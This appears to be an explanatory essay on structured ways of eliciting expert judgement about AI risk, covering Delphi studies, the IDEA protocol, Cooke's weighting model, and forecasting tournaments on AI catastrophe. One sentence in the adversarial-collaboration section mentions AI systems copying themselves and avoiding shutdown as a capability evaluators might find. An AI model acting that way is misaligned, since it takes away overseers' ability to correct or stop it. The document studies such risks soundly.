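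Experts can disagree about a danger and still agree about a rule. Suppose a rule costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if a disaster would otherwise happen. The rule is worth having when the probability of the disaster is above *C/L*. A reporting rule that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth having at any probability above 1%. A ban that costs 200 and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth having only above 20%. Three experts who put the chance at 2%, 5% and 15% disagree widely about the danger, but all should support the reporting rule and oppose the ban. Adding an expert at 30% would divide them over the ban, and adding Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01% would divide them over the reporting rule as well. It is therefore useful to ask whether witnesses disagree enough to change the decision.

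The two sides in this dispute agree more than the quotations suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the article by 17 researchers that Casper and colleagues criticise most, requires strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy. It also calls for registration and incident reporting, but doesn't specify what regulators should do about them. If one researcher from each side testified, a committee might conclude that experts are split over whether to regulate AI, even though they differ mainly over whether the government must require developers to supply the evidence.

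According to Casper and colleagues, five of that article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The article named only their universities. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. These ties do not make the article's argument wrong, but a legislator who judged the authors by their listed employers would have counted all five as academics.

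## Ways to measure expert opinion directly

A legislator who hears a scientist call for more research cannot tell from the hearing whether the rest of the field agrees. A direct way to find out is to ask the field through structured elicitation, which collects experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, with set questions, recorded answers and a rule for combining them. Engineers and scientists have long used it for nuclear safety, volcanoes and disease, and researchers now apply it to AI. Some procedures measure how far experts agree. Others aim for the most accurate estimate, even if that means giving most of the panel no weight, so readers should not mistake their results for a consensus.

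### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963, after work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It usually runs as follows:

1. The organisers choose a group of experts and send each of them the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and anonymously, often with reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
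4. Each expert may revise their answers, and the organisers repeat the cycle once or twice.
5. The organisers report the final answers and whether they meet a threshold for consensus.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a Nobel laureate without either knowing who the other is. But people who see the group's average may move towards it because it is the average. First-round answers are therefore better evidence of what experts think independently, while last-round answers are better evidence of what they think after hearing objections. If organisers publish only the last round, readers can't tell how much of the agreement the procedure produced.

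Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi between September and November 2025. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, and each rated only the risks they said they knew. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. Five risks stayed above 10% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

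These averages do not show a consensus on how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity and report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. When they asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

They did set a threshold for two other questions, which groups are vulnerable to each risk and which are responsible for dealing with it. Experts answered on a five-point scale, and consensus required at least 90% of them to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Readers can check a result against this rule, which they can't do with the UN panel's "broad consensus". Experts agreed mostly about extremes, meeting the threshold for 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14%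 of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale probably contributed to this pattern, because everyone who thought a group was at least extremely vulnerable had to choose 5, the highest rating.

Saeri and colleagues defined experts by subject and experience rather than by degree. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so the group consists of specialists in AI risk, not AI researchers in general. The organisers emailed people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. They could track the first two routes, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey. The other 109 participants, about two fifths of the total, seem to have come by the other routes, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations but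 didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

An earlier Delphi study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), was much smaller. In it, 15 of the 32 invited experts helped set priorities for research on forecasting, and 12 finished. With 12 people, one person changing their answer moves the result by about eight percentage points.

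### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to the Delphi method. Its name stands for its four steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out for use on AI:

- Investigate: each expert studies the same background material and makes a private estimate, with reasons.
- Discuss: the group sees a summary of the estimates and talks about where and why they differ.
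- Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
- Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates by a mathematical rule, such as taking the median.

The discussion resembles a committee meeting, but the experts never have to agree on a text. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes the discussion's purpose as clearing up ambiguous language, encouraging critical thinking and sharing evidence. SAGE's modellers, by contrast, met to agree on a common position.

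Experts who use IDEA give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the extremes. Experts' confidence levels differ, so analysts usually rescale the ranges to a common level before combining them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10 to 40% and 70% confidence. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies each extreme's distance from the best guess by 90/70, which gives about 7 to 46%.

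Most studies of AI that use this protocol concern cybercrime. The *Mapping* study showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical language model could solve, then asked them to estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. It repeated the question with harder tasks, which linked benchmark scores to estimates of real danger. A legislator could use such a link to interpret a newly announced score.

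Giving detailed estimates can take experts a lot of time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one model of ransomware attacks with ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for each benchmark. Few senior people have time for that, so a demanding protocol may limit who joins the panel.

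*Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models instead of human experts as the panelists. In one earlier experiment it cites, models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Simulated panels may become useful for estimating risks, but they cannot measure consensus among experts because no experts take part.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually count every participant equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. Only the analyst knows the true answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45%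 in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

An expert's weight is then

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ *α*, and 0 otherwise

Here *C* is the calibration score, *I* is the information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and *α* is a cutoff. The analyst scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. For *N* test questions, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* the expected share. The analyst calculates

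*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

over the four intervals. *T* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The table applies this to two experts who each answer ten questions.

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest | *T* | *C* |
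|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

For Expert A, *T* = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten questions, because matching the expected proportions exactly would require half an answer below the ranges and half an answer above them. Expert B's 90% ranges contained the truth for only two of the ten questions. Experts can also score lower for being too cautious. Someone whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the middle estimate, would score 0.55.

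For the information score, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range covered by an interval, the score for the question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), and *I* is the average over all questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

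Suppose the careful Expert A always gives the wide ranges and the overconfident Expert B always gives the narrow ones. A's product is about 0.03 and B's is 0.000006, so A would get about 5,000 times B's weight even without a cutoff. An expert who gives narrow ranges gets almost no weight unless those ranges are also well calibrated. The analyst sets the cutoff by treating the weighted combination of all the experts' distributions as one more expert and choosing the *α* that gives the combination the best score.

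Cooke's method does not classify experts by discipline or sector, so a committee could use it to compare an economist with an engineer without deciding which field the question belongs to. In an article in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, Cooke wrote that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, which committees usually rely on. But the combined estimate does not measure consensus. The method sometimes gives one expert all the weight, and the estimate could then contradict everyone else on the panel.

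#### Whether performance weights help

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally. They used 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They set the performance weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. The equally weighted forecasts were slightly better calibrated (an average score of 0.54 against 0.43), but the performance-weighted ones were much more precise.

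Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' best guesses, the usual way to combine them, produced a typical error 1.65 times as large as the best performance weights did, and 1.46 times as large as pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights. These figures imply that the equally weighted pool had an error only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement over averaging best guesses therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, which doesn't require weighting some experts more than others.

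In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while both pooled distributions had a median close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average without changing the median of a pooled distribution much.

Critics have questioned the reliability of the validation. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that an earlier comparison, covering 45 studies, tested the weights on the same questions used to set them and relied on Cooke's own measures of quality. Cooke and colleagues addressed the first criticism by holding back some questions for testing, but still judged the 49 studies by his measures. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports another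 argument for weighting experts equally, that the weights from Cooke's method are uncertain.

Calleo points out that the calibration score assumes the test questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, so one surprising event can produce many misses. In Calleo's simulations, a threshold that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about AI benchmarks would probably be particularly prone to this problem, since one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on all of them.

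#### The ice-sheet elicitation

In 2007 IPCC authors declined to give an upper limit for sea-level rise because their models could not produce one. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used Cooke's method to get such limits from specialists. Oppenheimer had criticized the IPCC's emphasis on consensus, and Cooke was a co-author of the paper. Cooke and colleagues' data list 20 experts and 16 test questions for the study.

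The experts' combined estimate was that ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 2 °C, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5 °C of warming, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. After adding melting glaciers and the expansion of seawater, Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a total rise of more than 2 metres this century. The experts also judged how likely different processes, such as melting in West and East Antarctica, were to reach extremes together. Including those links raised the estimates by about 15%. For 2200, the experts estimated a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres.

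Willy Aspinall, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Bristol press release that looking only at the IPCC's "likely" range may be misleading. The elicitation gave planners a high-end estimate with a stated probability.

The estimate still depends on how analysts combine the answers. After an earlier ice-sheet elicitation in 2013, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal proposed a different way to combine them. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended their original approach in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*. The test questions also cannot show whether someone who is well calibrated about recent measurements is well calibrated about Antarctica in 2200.

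### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known structured exercise on AI catastrophe is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid people who disagreed to persuade one another. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on nuclear war, disease, AI and related subjects. The experts qualified by their publications and work history, so the expert category mixes discipline with sector.

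Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the closest predictions. The table shows median forecasts for AI, from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means a population below 5,000.

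| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered. The two groups disagreed most about the size of the danger from AI and least about that from nuclear war. But when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

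In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts in four months of argument. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

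The format may also have contributed. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants complained that slow written exchanges between mostly anonymous usernames made it hard to pursue a disagreement. One commenter wrote that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Another, quoting the full report, wrote that 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting.

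#### Checking the short-run forecasts

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than extending the current trend.

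In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions about the near future had almost no correlation with opinions on long-term risk. Legislators therefore could not have settled the dispute about catastrophe by trusting the most accurate forecasters. Weighting the panelists' opinions by their accuracy would probably have left the panel's estimate of the danger much the same.

The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Combining forecasts is therefore useful even when the best forecasters are hard to identify.

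#### Eight weeks between two camps

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

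The sceptics' median forecast that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

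The organisers also asked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator like METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for the median pair.

The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045,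 and the sceptics' was 2450. Policymakers who heard one witness from each group would probably learn about the dispute but not about how much the groups agreed.

### Standing polls and mass surveys

Most legislative questions do not need eight weeks of argument and could be put to experts in a short poll. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly sends a short statement to panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe. Each economist agrees, disagrees or answers "uncertain", and gives a level of confidence. The Center publishes every answer under the economist's name, often with a comment, along with totals that give more weight to confident answers. Journalists can see how opinion splits and ask dissenters for their reasons.

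The Center picks a small number of members, so the results describe eminent economists, most of them in academia. Koehler took the economists' votes in his experiment from one of these panels. Such a poll shows a legislator exactly how opinion divides within a small, known group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel similarly polls several kinds of expert for AI forecasts.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, leads the Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus, which aims to poll very large numbers of scientists. A colleague at each scientist's institution emails them one statement to rate on a five-point scale, which takes seconds. In a 2023 trial, Vickers and his collaborators asked about 20,000 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. About a third replied, a much larger share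 than in Field's longer survey of AI researchers.

The trial did not concern AI, but its method would suit statements like Field's, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Surveying whole universities would also allow a comparison by discipline, which most records of AI panels do not allow. The organisers would need AI companies to take part, because a network of universities misses their staff. They would also need to report specialists' answers separately, as the climate surveys did.

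### Objections to expert probabilities

A study can precisely measure the opinions of a badly chosen group. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people in each camp. With 12 concerned participants and 11 sceptics, the median forecast would have been that of the least worried concerned participant. With the numbers reversed, it would have been that of the most worried sceptic. Inviting one more person could have changed the headline result a great deal without anyone changing their mind.

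How analysts summarise the answers can matter as much. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 11%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors often include extreme values, and showed with simulated data that averages of such forecasts may never settle on a stable value, however many experts take part. Averages of probabilities do settle, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but one person's estimate can still dominate the average of a small panel.

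Estimates also depend on how a study defines a catastrophe and summarizes its experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, about 60 times the chance the tournament's AI experts gave for AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues reported averages and counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the tournament reported medians and required about 800 million deaths. A senator who saw both numbers without these details could conclude that experts had become far more frightened in three years.

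Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more fundamental objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that forecasters have neither past cases to calibrate such probabilities against nor a tested theory to use instead. In their view, the estimates are forecasters' feelings expressed as numbers and are too unreliable to guide policy. They add that good scores on ordinary questions do not show that a forecaster can predict very rare events.

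Ten years without a disaster would provide little evidence for choosing between an expert who puts the chance of one at 1% a year and another who puts it at 0.1%. The first would have given that outcome about a 90% chance and the second about 99%, so the evidence would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Test questions of the kind Cooke uses could include AI benchmark scores, numbers of security incidents or rates of business adoption, but none would test a forecast of extinction directly.

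Wording may be an even larger problem. According to a comment under the announcement, people in a public survey accompanying the tournament gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it would probably be smaller among the tournament's participants.

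These objections weaken the tournament's results more as a guide to decisions than as a description of opinion. Even if every forecast was poor, the results show that superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of about eight on the chance of extinction, at 0.38% and 3%. But if a precaution is worth taking only when that chance exceeds 1%, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions, and no available test shows which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates. Organisers could help legislators find such policies by asking experts which measures they support, as well as how likely they think disaster is.

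### What a sound design publishes

No procedure removes the judgement about who counts as an expert, but organisers can make that judgement visible. For a survey or an expert panel, they should publish the following:

- The candidate pool, with the rule for entering it. The rule should depend on what people have studied or worked on, never on what they concluded. People who nominated themselves, or whom a funder recommended, should appear as a separate group.
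- Each candidate's discipline and sector, recorded separately: the field of their training, the field of their recent work, their employer, and any company that pays them.
- The draw. Organisers should divide the pool into groups, such as academic computer scientists, company researchers, economists and safety researchers, and pick names at random within each. This is a stratified random draw, and it stops organisers from choosing individuals for their opinions.
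- How many people in each group the organisers invited, how many replied and how many dropped out. A panel should also report who declined a seat and who replaced them.
- The exact questions, the answers by group from the first round and the last, and the minority's reasons.

As a made-up example, suppose a pool of experts contains 60% academics, 30% company researchers and 10% safety researchers. The organisers invite 200 people from each group and ask them whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

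| Group | Share of pool | Replies | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 60% | 100 | 50% |
| Company researchers | 30% | 100 | 60% |
| Safety researchers | 10% | 100 | 10% |

A plain average of the 300 replies gives 40% agreement, because safety researchers supplied a third of the replies but are only a tenth of the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 49%, with a margin of error of about seven points. Someone who thinks safety researchers know the subject best could give them half the weight and the other two groups a quarter each, and would get about 33%. Readers can calculate either weighted figure from the published group results and see that the two differ only in how much each group's opinion counts.

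The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was invited. Half of those invited did not reply, so the true figure for the pool could in principle be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Organisers can narrow this range by randomly choosing, say, 30 non-respondents from each group and phoning them, paying them or asking them just one question. If their answers resemble those of the people who first replied, the low response rate matters less, and if they differ, the organisers can correct the estimate.

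A committee filling a few seats can borrow part of the design. A lottery alone might miss the one engineer who investigated the incident under discussion, so for a panel of five, the chair could choose two witnesses for what they know, draw the other three by lot from a published pool, and say which were which. If the pool has been surveyed, the chair could also read out the results by group before the first witness speaks, so that committee members can compare each witness's answer with those of the witness's colleagues.
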